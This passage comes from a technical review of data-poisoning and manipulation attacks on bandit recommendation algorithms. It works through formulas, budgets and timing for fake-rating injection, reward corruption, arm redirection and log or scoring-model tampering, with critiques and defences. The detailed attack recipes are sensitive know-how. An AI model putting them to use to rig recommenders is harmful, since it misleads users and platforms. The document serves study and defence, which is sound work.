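In the first phase, the attacker gives the target zeros too, so that all arms look equally bad and the learner spreads its pulls evenly. Each arm then gets about $C_1/K$ zeros. If the attacker spared the target, the learner would start to favour it immediately and would pull the rivals too rarely for the attacker to give them many zeros. The rivals' zeros have to be enough for the rest of the run, because every reward in the third phase is genuine.

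A rival with $N$ zeros has only its exploration bonus to recommend it. UCB stays away until the end if $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N} \le h$, which means

$$N \ge \frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{h^2}.$$

In the running example this is 14 zeros per restaurant, so the first phase lasts 140 rounds. The target now has 14 zeros of its own, and six ratings of 1 bring its average back up to 0.3. UCB may try the other restaurants once more before it gets to the target, so the second phase takes about 15 rounds. If every genuine rating equals its restaurant's mean, UCB then recommends the target in all the remaining rounds, more than 999,800 of them. (With noisy ratings the attacker would want some slack in both phases.)

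This amounts to a weak attacker's budget of about 80. The attacker who watches every choice and sets only the rivals' ratings to zero needs 63, so being unable to watch makes surprisingly little difference here.

Xu and colleagues count corrupted rounds, $C_1 + C_2$, and prove that order $K\log T/h^2$ of them are enough to make UCB pull the target in all but about that many rounds, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$. The order is the same for a version of Thompson sampling designed for yes-or-no rewards.

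ε-greedy is harder to fool this way if it explores with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, because it continues to collect genuine ratings of the rivals after the attack has stopped. The number of corrupted rounds is of order $\epsilon T/h + K$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the running example, each rival gets about 1,000 random visits and as many genuine ratings averaging 0.5. To hold its average below 0.3, the attacker must have planted at least 667 zeros, which takes nearly 7,000 rounds if the learner spreads its early pulls evenly over ten arms.

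The paper's simulations run for 50,000 rounds with two arms, whose means are 0.9 and 0.8. The second arm is the target. For UCB and Thompson sampling, the attacker corrupted 34 rounds in the first phase and 66 in the second. For ε-greedy, it corrupted 150 in each phase. After the first phase, UCB and Thompson sampling almost never pulled the better arm again, and ε-greedy pulled it only when exploring. The figure of 34 is $K\log T/h^2$ with $h = 0.8$. This is an easy case for the attacker because the target's mean is far above the floor and close to that of the only other arm.

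The attack needs a much longer first phase when the target's mean is close to the floor. In the running example, with its other numbers unchanged, this phase lasts about 1,250 rounds for $h = 0.1$ and about 14,000 for $h = 0.03$. Below roughly $h = 0.0035$, the formula gives more than the full million rounds. If the target's mean equals the floor, the rivals' zeros match the target's genuine rewards, so no number of zeros makes the target look better. The rewards of 1 from the second phase don't solve this, since genuine ratings of the target dilute them for the rest of the run.

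The attacker needs to know the target's mean to choose $C_1$ and $C_2$. Xu and colleagues also give a version in which the attacker estimates the mean during the first phase, recording the target's genuine rewards while replacing them with zeros. The attacker stops estimating when a lower confidence bound on the mean is at least twice the remaining uncertainty, and the order of the attack cost stays the same for UCB. Their stopping rule uses the number of times the learner has pulled the target, which an attacker who can't see the learner's choices wouldn't know. This looks easy to fix, because the attacker in their model sees a genuine reward for every arm in every round and could count rounds instead.

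### Which learners are vulnerable to it?

Xu and colleagues define a class of *mean-based* algorithms by three conditions:

- The probability of choosing each arm depends only on the arms' average rewards and pull counts.
- Raising an arm's average, with everything else equal, never makes the learner less likely to choose it.
- If an arm's average is not the highest, more pulls with the same average never make the learner more likely to choose it.

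Xu and colleagues prove that every mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret without corruption has linear regret on some problem when an attacker corrupts a vanishing share of the rounds. UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are all mean-based.

The proof compares three worlds. In the first, the attacker carries out all three phases. In the second, the attacker corrupts only the opening rounds, and a learner with low regret there would pull the target almost always during phase two of the first world. In the third, nobody interferes, and a learner with low regret there would rarely pull the best arm during phase three of the first world. A learner that does well in the second and third worlds therefore has linear regret in the first. The general theorem shows only that this happens on at least one bandit problem, whereas the results for the three named algorithms show that the attacker can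 control the learner whenever the target's mean is not too close to the floor.

The weakness comes from the first condition. An average gives the first hundred rewards the same weight as any later hundred, and the learner can use a pull count to judge how much noise to expect but not to detect bias. Exp3, a randomised algorithm for rewards that follow no fixed distribution, does not base its choices on averages and is outside the class. Its regret guarantee covers any rewards that an adversary fixes before the learner draws an arm. This attack therefore can't make its regret linear, but the guarantee does not cover strong attackers.

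### Falsifying only which arm the learner pulled

Liu and Lai study an attacker who changes which arm is pulled but does not alter the reward that arm returns. Every false reward is therefore a real draw from another arm, so it is automatically valid.

If the attacker knew the means, it would redirect every pull of a rival to the worst arm. The rivals would all appear to have the worst arm's mean, $\mu_W$, and the target would look best as long as its own mean is higher. An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm. Liu and Lai's attacker leaves the first $K$ rounds alone, and from then on redirects each pull of a rival to the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound,

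$$\arg\min_i \left\{\hat\mu_i^0 - \beta(N_i^0)\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu_i^0$ and $N_i^0$ are the average and the number of rewards that really came from arm $i$. This is UCB turned upside down. The attacker is in effect running its own bandit algorithm to look for the worst arm, and like UCB it soon spends most of its pulls on the arm it is looking for.

The worst arm's mean now replaces the reward floor, and the gap $g = \mu_K - \mu_W$ replaces $h$. If the worst arm is the only one with a lower mean than the target, Liu and Lai's bound on the number of redirected rounds for UCB is of order $K^2\sigma^2\log T/g^2$. Arms only slightly better than the worst one increase this number, because the attacker needs longer to distinguish them from it.

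They tested the attack on ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0, a target with mean 0.2, $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten million rounds. UCB pulled the target in nearly every round, although eight of the other nine arms were better. With these settings, their theorem gives an upper bound of about 27,000 redirected rounds, or 0.27% of the total.

The attack fails in the running example, where the target is the worst arm. Redirecting a rival's diners to the target only makes the rival look as good as the target. If every rating equals its restaurant's mean, UCB then splits its recommendations evenly between the ten restaurants, and the attacker has to redirect nine diners out of ten forever. Redirecting the target's diners to a better restaurant would raise the target's average, but the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round. Liu and Lai prove that, with a logarithmic number of redirections,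 no attacker can make UCB pull the worst arm in more than $T - O(T^\alpha)$ rounds, where $\alpha < 9/(64K)$. The theorem is much weaker than the example suggests, because for ten arms $\alpha$ is below 0.015 and $T^\alpha$ is less than 2 at a million rounds.

Their defence, *maximum offset UCB*, needs an upper bound $A$ on the number of redirected rounds. Of the $N$ ratings recorded for an arm, at most $A$ came from another arm, and each of those shifted the expected total by at most the gap between the best and worst means. The arm's true mean is therefore at most its average, plus $A$ times that gap divided by $N$, plus an allowance for noise. The algorithm first pulls every arm $2A$ times. It then behaves like UCB with this larger bonus, using a cautious estimate from the data in place of the unknown gap.

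The resulting regret is $O(\max\{\log T, A\})$, so an attacker with $\log T$ redirections can no longer do serious damage. In simulations with up to 2,000 redirections and $A = 3{,}000$, the algorithm performed almost as well under attack as without one, while UCB's regret grew linearly. However, the order notation obscures how much initial exploration this protection requires. With ten arms and $A = 3{,}000$, the learner spends its first 60,000 rounds trying every arm equally often, whether or not anyone is attacking. In the running example, if $A$ were 50,000, these initial pulls would take up all million rounds.

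### Why a restaurant that can only promote itself gets much less

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) found in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are robust without modification. This seems to conflict with all these attacks.

In their model the arms are the manipulators. A restaurant wants as many recommendations as possible and can change its own reward whenever the learner pulls it, for example by giving the diner a discount, but it can't touch any other restaurant's rewards. Arm $i$ has a budget $B_i$ for the total change over the whole run. (*Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) stresses that these improvements are fake and that the learner doesn't realise it.) For UCB, Feng and colleagues prove that the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is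 at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{3B_i}{\Delta_i},\; \frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_i^2}\right\} + 3,$$

whatever strategy the arms use. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives regret of order $\max\{B, K\log T\}$, where $B$ is the total budget. The order is the same for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling.

In the running example, the second term is about 280, so a budget below about 19 does not increase the bound. Each unit of budget beyond that allows the target at most 15 more recommendations. The strong attacker who set the rivals' ratings to zero used a budget of 63 and got the target recommended in all but 126 of a million rounds. If the target restaurant used the same budget on its own ratings, it would get fewer than 950 recommendations.

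The reason is that genuine ratings keep arriving for a restaurant that promotes itself and dilute the false ones, so the more often it is chosen, the more false reward it must add. The successful attacks avoid this by lowering the rewards of better arms. In the model of Feng and colleagues, nobody can lower the best arm's rewards, and their whole result depends on this assumption. Their bound holds even if a single adversary controls all the other arms and can lower those arms' rewards as well as raise them. For example, if an attacker sets the ratings of eight of the nine rival restaurants to zero but cannot change the ninth's, UCB settles on the ninth and the target gains nothing.

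A separate result shows that the bound has the right order. Against UCB, an arm's best strategy is to use its whole budget on its first pull, whatever the other arms do. This holds even though the early jump in the arm's average attracts pulls that dilute the jump and shrink the arm's exploration bonus. If every arm plays this way and only one arm is inferior, the regret is at least $B/2$ minus a logarithmic term. When rewards have an upper limit, the arm instead raises each reward to the maximum until its budget runs out, and the lower bound on regret changes only by another logarithmic term.

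Feng and colleagues simulated three arms with means 5, 8 and 10 for 10,000 rounds. Regret grew roughly in proportion to the total budget of the two weaker arms, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best arm a budget too made little difference. They point out that the robustness result also applies when a platform pays users to try unfamiliar options and the users overrate them in return, since that bias only raises rewards. The result does not apply to a restaurant that can lower its competitors' rewards by posting bad reviews of them.

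## How can a limited number of fake records steer the learner?

In Zeng and colleagues' fake data injection model, the attacker can add fake records in any round but can't alter or delete genuine feedback. For example, a restaurant owner who opens enough accounts can lower competitors' average ratings without access to anyone else's ratings. They measure the size of an attack by both the number of fake records and the total distance between the fake rewards and the true means of their arms. A successful attack must keep both to a vanishing share of $T$.

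Unlike an attacker who rewrites rewards, one who injects fake records leaves the genuine ratings in place and has to outweigh them. But this attacker doesn't need to wait for the learner to pull a rival arm, and each fake record also raises the rival's count, which shrinks its exploration bonus. A fake zero therefore lowers the rival's UCB index by reducing both its average rating and its exploration bonus.

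The model assumes that the app accepts ratings of restaurants it did not recommend to the account. An ad system that counts clicks only on ads it has just served is closer to the older model, because a bot can respond only to the arm that the learner chose. The attacks below also use each arm's current average and record count. A public review page may show both, but an ad platform does not normally publish them.

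### Does anyone attack real systems this way?

Fake reviews are easy to buy. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, watched the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. They found about 23 groups on a typical day in 2020, with about 16,000 members each and 568 requests per group per day. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, then the seller refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission.

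Every review that He and colleagues saw sellers buying was positive. They suggest two reasons. A seller who wants a bad review of a competitor has to pay the full price of the competitor's product, whereas a refund on the seller's own product mostly returns money that the sale brought in. The benefit is also smaller, since customers who turn away from one competitor may go to any of the others. The attacks of Zeng and colleagues rely entirely on bad reviews of rivals, and they need them for every rival. On a site that doesn't ask for proof of purchase a bad review may cost no more than a good one, but the evidence from Amazon is about promotion. (*Beyond Reward Suppression*, the later paper by Zeng and colleagues on attacks before launch, starts from this mismatch.)

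Fake clicks are common too, although most of the documented fraud is meant to make money rather than steer a learner. The U.S. Department of Justice describes two men who collected advertising revenue by programming computers to load ads on fabricated webpages. It also reports that Aleksandr Zhukov received a ten-year sentence for a fraud that took more than \$7 million. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) gives a sense of how much false feedback ad systems receive. It summarises Mike Ryan's analysis of more than 550 million e-commerce clicks from the last quarter of 2025. Nearly a fifth of the clicks on Google's Display Network were invalid, but he thinks most of those were accidents. On the sites of Google's search partners, just over a tenth were invalid, and most of those looked deliberate.

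*Ghost clicks, real advertising losses* (The Media Online, 2026) comes closest to reporting an attack on a learning system. According to the article, fake clicks make a fraudulent ad placement look successful, automated bidding software sends more of the budget there, and the extra budget pays for more fake clicks. This is plausible, and it would be a case of manipulated feedback steering a learner. But the article describes no experiment and doesn't specify what kind of algorithm the bidding software uses, and its author's firm sells services to advertisers worried about fraud.

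There appears to be no public record of an attack on a deployed bandit. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because few people could find out if one had. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders and regulators usually can't get the internal data that platforms use to spot fake reviews. An outsider would find it even harder to show that the fakes had changed a learner's choices.

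### The suppression lemma

The attacks on UCB use a condition that is almost the same as that of Jun and colleagues. Suppose that at some round $t$ rival $i$ has $N_i$ records, fakes included, and that their average satisfies

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\ell_K, \qquad \hat\ell_K := \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - 3\sigma\delta_0 ,$$

where $\delta_0 > 0$ is a parameter of the attacker's choosing. The suppression lemma states that UCB will then leave the rival alone until at least round

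$$\exp(N_i\delta_0^2),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run.

The proof is Jun and colleagues' argument with $3\sigma\delta_0$ in place of their margin $\Delta_0$. UCB can return to the rival at a later round $s$ only if the rival's exploration bonus exceeds the margin:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log s}{N_i}} > 3\sigma\delta_0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \log s > N_i\delta_0^2 .$$

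The exponential comes from the logarithm in UCB's bonus. An unused arm's bonus grows so slowly that a moderate number of records can keep the arm out of use for a very long time. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$, every 25 extra records multiply that time by about $e$. A rival with 100 records returns after round 55 at the earliest, which gives no protection because the learner will usually have passed that round already. With 200 records it stays away until about round 3,000, with 300 until about round 163,000, and with 346 until just after round 1,000,000.

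Jun and colleagues solved the inequality for $N_i$ to limit how often UCB pulls a rival. An attacker who can post only occasionally needs to know how long the last batch of fake reviews will keep working, and can find out by solving the same inequality for the round instead.

### Injecting everything at once

In *Simultaneous Injection*, the attacker waits until rival $i$ has $\lceil \log T/\delta_0^2\rceil$ records, enough for the lemma to cover the rest of the run. The attacker then adds

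$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{\hat\mu_i - \hat\ell_K}{\hat\ell_K - r_{\min}}\left\lceil\frac{\log T}{\delta_0^2}\right\rceil \right\rceil$$

fake records with the lowest valid reward, and has finished with that rival. The fraction is a balance of weights. Each genuine rating is on average $\hat\mu_i - \hat\ell_K$ above the threshold, each fake one is $\hat\ell_K - r_{\min}$ below it, and the attacker adds fakes until the two sides cancel.

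In the running example with $\delta_0 = 0.2$, each rival needs 346 pulls. Assume for now that the target has 346 records as well. Then $\beta(346) \approx 0.032$, the margin $3\sigma\delta_0$ is 0.06, and the threshold is

$$0.3 - 0.065 - 0.06 = 0.175 .$$

To bring a rival restaurant's average down to 0.175, the attacker needs about 1.85 fake zeros for every genuine rating, because genuine ratings average 0.5, which is 0.325 above that level, and a zero is 0.175 below it. The attacker posts about 640 zeros per rival, or about 5,800 in all, and their total deviation from the rivals' true means is about 2,900. The fakes make up 0.6% of a million records, and UCB recommends the target in more than 99% of the genuine rounds.

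Zeng and colleagues note that the attacker can replace the zeros with any mixture of valid ratings whose average is below the threshold, but this takes more records. In the example, a mixture averaging 0.1 takes about 1,500 fake records per rival instead of 640.

The attack uses more fake records than the lemma requires. Fake records count towards $N_i$, so each rival has 988 records after the injection and, by the lemma, UCB avoids the rivals until about round $10^{17}$. An attacker who acted when the rival had 121 genuine ratings would need only 225 zeros to reach 346 records with the required average. A larger margin also helps up to a point. With $\delta_0 = 0.5$ and the same 346 records for the target, the attacker waits for only 56 pulls and adds 273 zeros per rival. But a larger margin lowers the threshold, and once $3\sigma\delta_0$ approaches the target height $h$, no number of zeros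 is enough.

For Simultaneous Injection, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of fakes for rival $i$ is at most of order

$$\frac{D_i + 4\beta(1) + 3\sigma\delta_0}{h - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0}\cdot\frac{\log T}{\delta_0^2}.$$

For fixed means and noise, this is logarithmic in $T$. The number of records that belong to rivals is also logarithmic in $T$, so the attack meets the definition of success.

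### An assumption that click data cannot satisfy

The denominator in this bound has to be positive, which is why Zeng and colleagues need their strict assumption about the reward floor,

$$r_{\min} \le \mu_K - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0 .$$

The term $3\beta(1)$ covers a target with a single rating. Its average may already be $\beta(1)$ too low, and the attacker then subtracts another $2\beta(1)$ from it.

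For clicks the natural noise parameter is $\sigma = 0.5$. With $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$3\beta(1) = 1.5\sqrt{2\log 658} \approx 5.4 .$$

The target's mean would have to be at least 5.4 above the lowest valid reward, but the scale is only 1 wide. The assumption therefore can't hold for clicks, whatever the target's mean is. In the running example with $\delta_0 = 0.2$, it would hold only if $\sigma$ were below about 0.026, which would require diners to agree almost perfectly on a restaurant.

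The weaker condition that Zeng and colleagues offer, which has to hold only in the round when the attacker injects, is

$$r_{\min} < \hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)) - \eta$$

for some fixed $\eta > 0$. (For the formula above to work, $\eta$ must be at least as large as the margin $3\sigma\delta_0$.) The difficulty is that the target needs enough ratings first, and UCB seldom tries it before the attack, since it looks like the worst arm.

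In the running example, the rivals reach 346 pulls at about round 3,100. By then the target has had only about 12 of the 17 pulls it needs, so the attack can't go ahead. The target also won't reach the 346 records assumed above on its own, because UCB recommends it at most about 133 times in a million rounds. The attacker could add fake ratings of 0.3 to the target's record, but would learn nothing from them about the target's true mean, and the confidence radius covers only genuine ratings.

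With yes-or-no feedback, the margin alone can make the attack impossible. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta_0 = 0.2$, then $3\sigma\delta_0 = 0.3$, so a target that 30% of users click on cannot meet the condition, however many records it has. The attacker would have to choose a smaller $\delta_0$ and wait for correspondingly more pulls.

### Spreading the injections out

Hundreds of one-star reviews in an hour are likely to attract attention. *Periodic Bounded Injection* therefore limits each batch to $f$ fake records per arm, with at least $R_i$ rounds between batches for the same rival. The total number of fakes, $n_i$, is the same as before. The only new problem is choosing an interval short enough that UCB doesn't return to a rival before its suppression is complete.

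After $c$ batches the rival has $N_i + fc$ records, with average

$$\tilde\mu_i(c) = \frac{N_i\hat\mu_i + fc\,r_{\min}}{N_i + fc}.$$

Write $L = \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K)$ for the level that the target's average will stay above. The rival remains unattractive at round $s$ if its index is at most $L$, which gives

$$s \le \exp\left((N_i + fc)\left(\frac{L - \tilde\mu_i(c)}{3\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

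The next batch is due at round $t + c(f + R_i)$. Setting this round equal to the bound and solving for $R_i$ gives a permitted wait for each $c$, and the attacker uses the shortest one. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, this was generally the wait after the first batch, when the rival has the fewest fake records.

Periodic Bounded Injection has the same proven guarantee as Simultaneous Injection. If the attacker completes the schedule, each rival receives the same fake records as under Simultaneous Injection. If the run ends first, the attacker has injected fewer records, and UCB has still avoided the rival until then.

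This argument requires the first batch to push the rival's average below $L$. The formula doesn't reflect this requirement because it squares $L - \tilde\mu_i(c)$, which gives the same answer whether the rival is above or below the target. In the running example, where every arm has 346 records, a batch of ten zeros lowers a rival's average from 0.5 to 0.486, while $L$ is 0.235. UCB would immediately return to that rival, yet the formula allows a wait of about $10^{108}$ rounds. The first batch would need nearly 400 zeros to bring the rival's average down to $L$, and about 500 to keep UCB away for any useful length of time. A second batch of that size would complete the attack, so the attack would hardly be periodic.

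Small batches work much better if the attacker starts early. Suppose that after the first pass, when each restaurant has one rating equal to its mean, the attacker posts ten zeros for each rival. Each rival's average falls to 0.045, and UCB doesn't try it again until after round 2,700. Meanwhile, UCB recommends the target almost every time, so the attacker soon knows the target's mean fairly precisely. A second batch of ten at round 2,500 brings each rival to 21 records averaging 0.024. By then the target's average is reliable to within about 0.014, and the suppression lemma, with $\delta_0 \approx 0.83$, applies for the rest of the million rounds. The two batches total 180 fake zeros for the nine rivals, compared with 5,800 for the attack that waits.

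The first of these batches might not work. With one genuine rating of the target, $\beta(1)$ is 0.36, and the attacker can't be sure that the target's mean is far enough above the floor for ten zeros to suffice. Simultaneous Injection avoids this risk by acting only when the threshold is certain, but that requirement prevents it from acting in the running example.

### The MovieLens experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested both attacks on UCB with data from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They sampled ten films, converted the ratings to yes-or-no form, and used each film's mean as its probability of a positive simulated reward. The target was the least popular film. They set $\sigma = 0.5$, $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and $f = 10$, and ran each setting 20 times.

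At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time under both attacks. The waiting period accounts for nearly all of the remaining rounds, since nine rivals with 346 pulls each take up 0.31% of the total. When the researchers instead injected the same fake records at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02% of the time.

The running example suggests why timing matters so much. Halfway through an unattacked run, each rival has about 55,000 genuine ratings, so 640 zeros lower its average only from 0.5 to 0.494. An attacker who wants to use few fakes has to post them before genuine ratings pile up. The comparison is weaker evidence for the waiting rule itself, because a random date in a million-round run is nearly always far too late. Comparing the waiting rule with a simple one, such as posting the same zeros in the first thousand rounds, would have been a harder test.

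It is also doubtful that the fake rewards in this experiment were valid. The reported settings include a highest reward of 1 but no lowest reward, and the results are hard to reconcile with a lowest reward of 0. Under random timing, UCB chose the target about 200 times. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an arm with 200 records still has a bonus of 0.39 at the end of the run. UCB would pass over it only if its average were nearly 0.4 below that of the leading film, and so at most about 0.62. Subtracting $2\beta(200)$, which is 0.41, and the margin of 0.3 gives a threshold of about $-0.09$ or lower. The threshold would have been lower still when the attacks began, because the target had fewer records then. Ratings of 0 can't bring an average below zero, so if the attacks followed the published formula, they must have used negative fake rewards. In that case the experiment confirms that the timing works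 but doesn't show that valid yes-or-no feedback is enough.

### Learners other than UCB

The same approach extends to any learner that rarely returns to an arm with a poor average. Zeng and colleagues call an algorithm *suppression-bounded* if, with high probability, it pulls arm $i$ at most $B_i$ more times once the arm's average stays below the highest average for the rest of the run, where $B_i$ is known. Like Xu and colleagues' mean-based class, this class includes UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, but it is defined by how often a learner returns to a bad-looking arm rather than by how it sets its probabilities.

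An attacker who knows $B_i$ can pay for the future pulls in advance. Let $N_i^0$ be the number of genuine ratings of the rival so far and $U_i = \hat\mu_i^0 + 2\beta(N_i^0)$ a safe upper limit on what its genuine average will be later. Define $L_K$ as the corresponding lower limit for the target's genuine average. Even if $B_i$ more genuine ratings arrive, the rival's average stays below $L_K$ provided that

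$$U_i\,(N_i^0 + B_i) + n_i r_{\min} < L_K\,(N_i^0 + B_i + n_i),$$

which rearranges to

$$n_i > \frac{U_i - L_K}{L_K - r_{\min}}\,(N_i^0 + B_i).$$

The average stays low only if there are at most $B_i$ further pulls, and there are at most $B_i$ further pulls only if the average stays low. This isn't circular, because the pulls come one at a time. The average starts low, and it can't rise above $L_K$ before the learner has used up the $B_i$ pulls that the attacker has already allowed for.

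The attack therefore needs few fake records when $N_i^0$ and $B_i$ are both small compared with $T$. For ε-greedy, $B_i$ is the expected number of random visits plus a margin for chance variation. Under the usual schedule with $c = 1$, $B_i$ is about 15 for each rival in the running example if the attacker acts at round 3,500. With a constant exploration rate of 1%, it is about 1,100 and grows in proportion to $T$.

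The definition requires only that the rival's average be lower than the best one, however slightly, but UCB pulls an arm with a slightly lower average almost as often as the best arm. The limits that Zeng and colleagues derive for UCB and Thompson sampling therefore assume a definite gap $g$ between the averages, which the attacker has to create by adding some extra fake records. These limits are of order $\sigma^2\log T/g^2$ for UCB and $\log(KT/\delta)/g^2$ for Thompson sampling.

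Thompson sampling also has its own version of the suppression lemma. The attacker has to allow for an unusually high draw for the rival and an unusually low one for the target, and in the simple form of the algorithm the spread of the draws is $1/\sqrt{N}$ whatever the noise in the rewards. In place of $3\sigma\delta_0$, the margin is

$$\sqrt{2\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta} + 4N_i\delta_0^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_K}}\right).$$

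If the suppression is to last the million rounds of the running example, the square root at the front is about 8.3. The threshold would then rise above zero only after the rival and the target each had about 3,600 records.

The experiment on Thompson sampling used ten arms with means from 0.45 to 0.9, normally distributed rewards with $\sigma = 0.05$, and $\delta_0 = 1$. With an average of 17.65 fake records, both attacks made the learner choose the worst arm 99.99% of the time in a million rounds. Each rival arm had about two fake rewards and 14 genuine ones averaging around 0.7. Even if the target had unlimited records, the margin would be 2.2 and the threshold would be below $-1.7$. To pull a rival's average down that far, the two fakes would each have to be about $-19$ or lower, while practically all the genuine rewards lie between 0.25 and 1.1. The simulated learner accepted such values,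 but any system that checks the range of its data would reject them.

### How genuine feedback dilutes the fakes

All of these guarantees assume that a genuine rating arrives only when the learner chooses the arm. Under that assumption, once UCB stops choosing a restaurant, nobody rates it, and the fake zeros keep their full weight until the end. But diners also find restaurants without the app. If they can rate those restaurants in the app, each rating reduces the weight of the fake ones.

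Zeng and colleagues account for this by adding the number of unsolicited genuine ratings, $Q_i(T)$, to $B_i$ in the formula above. If $Q_i(T)$ is a vanishing share of $T$, so is the number of fakes the attacker needs. If unsolicited ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to post fakes at a steady rate too, in which case the attack no longer counts as a success.

Even a low rate of unsolicited ratings greatly increases the number of fake ratings the attacker needs. Suppose that each rival in the running example receives one unsolicited rating per hundred rounds, or 10,000 over the whole run. If these genuine ratings average 0.5, the attacker must add two fake zeros for every three of them just to hold a rival's average at 0.3. That is about 6,700 fake ratings for each rival and 60,000 for all nine, ten times as many as in the original calculation and more than 300 times as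 many as in the early attack with two small batches.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The attacker can review any restaurant at any time only because the app accepts ratings it didn't ask for, and such an app would normally accept them from real diners too. An app that learns only from ratings of its own recommendations would keep out honest unsolicited ratings, but it would also limit the attacker to reviewing whatever the app recommends to the fake accounts. The attack would work best against an app that accepts unsolicited ratings but gets few from real diners, such as a new app whose users visit only the restaurants it recommends.

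## What can an attacker do who acts only before deployment?

Fake ratings do the most damage before genuine ratings accumulate, and the earliest opportunity to insert them is before the app launches. If the company warm-starts its learner from a log of past ratings, an attacker who gets fake ratings into that log may never need access again.

Companies use warm starts because a log can supply many of the pulls that UCB would otherwise make on inferior arms. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* (2012), Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that a logarithmic amount of past data can reduce regret from logarithmic to constant. The simplest method treats the log as the learner's own experience, so each arm starts with its average reward and pull count from the log. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), for example, simulates a bandit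 that starts with data from a fixed A/B test.

The same mechanism can work against the learner. If the log makes a good restaurant look bad, UCB starts with enough evidence to avoid it and then collects few of the genuine ratings that would correct the error. This can happen without an attacker. In an experiment in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the log came from a policy that favoured the wrong options. When the log was short and strongly biased, both Thompson sampling and a learner that always took the best-looking option lost reward by following it.

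### Editing the logged rewards

Liu and Shroff, whose online attack works without knowing the learner's algorithm, also studied learners that update in batches. A news site, for example, might store the day's clicks and update its learner at night, which gives an attacker time to edit the stored rewards. If the attacker changes logged reward $s$ by $x_s$, the best attack on UCB solves

$$\min_x \sum_s x_s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{index}_K \ge \text{index}_i + \xi \ \text{ for every rival } i,$$

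where the indices are those of the next round and $\xi$ is a small margin. The pull counts in the log are fixed, so the exploration bonuses are constants and each average is a linear function of the changes. This makes the problem a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists because nothing limits the size of a change. For ε-greedy the constraints compare averages only. For Thompson sampling, which can always make an unlucky draw, Liu and Shroff require the target to win with probability at least $1-\delta$ and replace this requirement with a stricter one that is convex.

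The simulations used five arms and a log of 1,000 rounds, with the worst arm as the target. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials. The vector of changes to the rewards was less than 10% as long as the vector of rewards for ε-greedy, less than 2% for UCB and less than 5% for Thompson sampling.

The running example suggests why an attacker can steer UCB with such small changes to the ratings. Each pull shrinks the leading arm's bonus, so the indices stay close together. In round 1,000 the rivals' indices were 0.575 and the target's was 0.563, and raising each of the target's nine ratings by about 0.013 is enough to make UCB choose it next. But the attack's constraint covers only that one decision. After one genuine rating of 0.3, the target's index drops to about 0.561 and UCB goes back to the rivals. A site that updates only at night would show the target all the next day, after which the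 attacker would have to alter the ratings again.

### Tampering with the model that assigns the rewards

Some learners get their rewards from a program instead of people. For example, researchers comparing image generators can treat each generator as an arm and have a public scoring model rate the images. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who slightly alters the scoring model's weights before the comparison begins, without changing the log.

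In the simplest case, an image is a vector $X$ of $d$ numbers and its score is $w^\top X$. The attacker replaces $w$ with $w + v$. Since the attacker has the logged images, they know which image each generator will return on each pull. UCB will then choose a particular arm in a given round if $v$ satisfies certain linear inequalities, and finding the shortest such $v$ is again a quadratic program. Dictating the entire sequence of choices takes $(T-K)(K-1)$ inequalities. If there are more weights than inequalities and the images vary in every direction, a solution exists with probability 1.

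Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the necessary change gets smaller as $d$ grows. With many weights and few images, the attacker can find a direction in which one generator's images happen to differ from another's, and a small change in that direction reverses the ranking. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect in their tests, even when they were larger. The theorem itself says little about realistic sizes. It bounds the length of $v$ by order

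$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3\log T\,\log d}{Kd}}$$

for a $w$ of length 1. With three arms, 100 rounds and a constant of 1, this is larger than $w$ itself until $d$ reaches about 26 million.

The experiments are better evidence. Hosseini and colleagues ran UCB on images from five generators for 30 prompts, scored the images with two widely used public models, and altered only a small subset of each scoring model's weights. For about 80% of prompts, the attack's success rate was between 90% and 100%. Shuffling the first half of the log before the run made the attack much less effective, and shuffling more of it weakened the attack further, presumably because the attacker had fitted the change to the order in which the images would appear. The researchers regard shuffling as a partial defence.

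In this setting, the attacker can see every image that will produce a reward. In a restaurant app, however, future ratings don't exist when the attacker tampers with the log, so the attack has to work despite feedback that nobody can predict.

### How many fakes should promote the target?

Zeng and colleagues' *Beyond Reward Suppression* analyses this problem for fake records with valid rewards. The attacker sees the genuine log, knows the learner's algorithm, the horizon and the range of valid rewards, and can add any number of records before launch. The attacker wants UCB to choose the target in every round after launch, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using as few added records as possible. Here $T$ counts both the records in the log and the rounds that follow.

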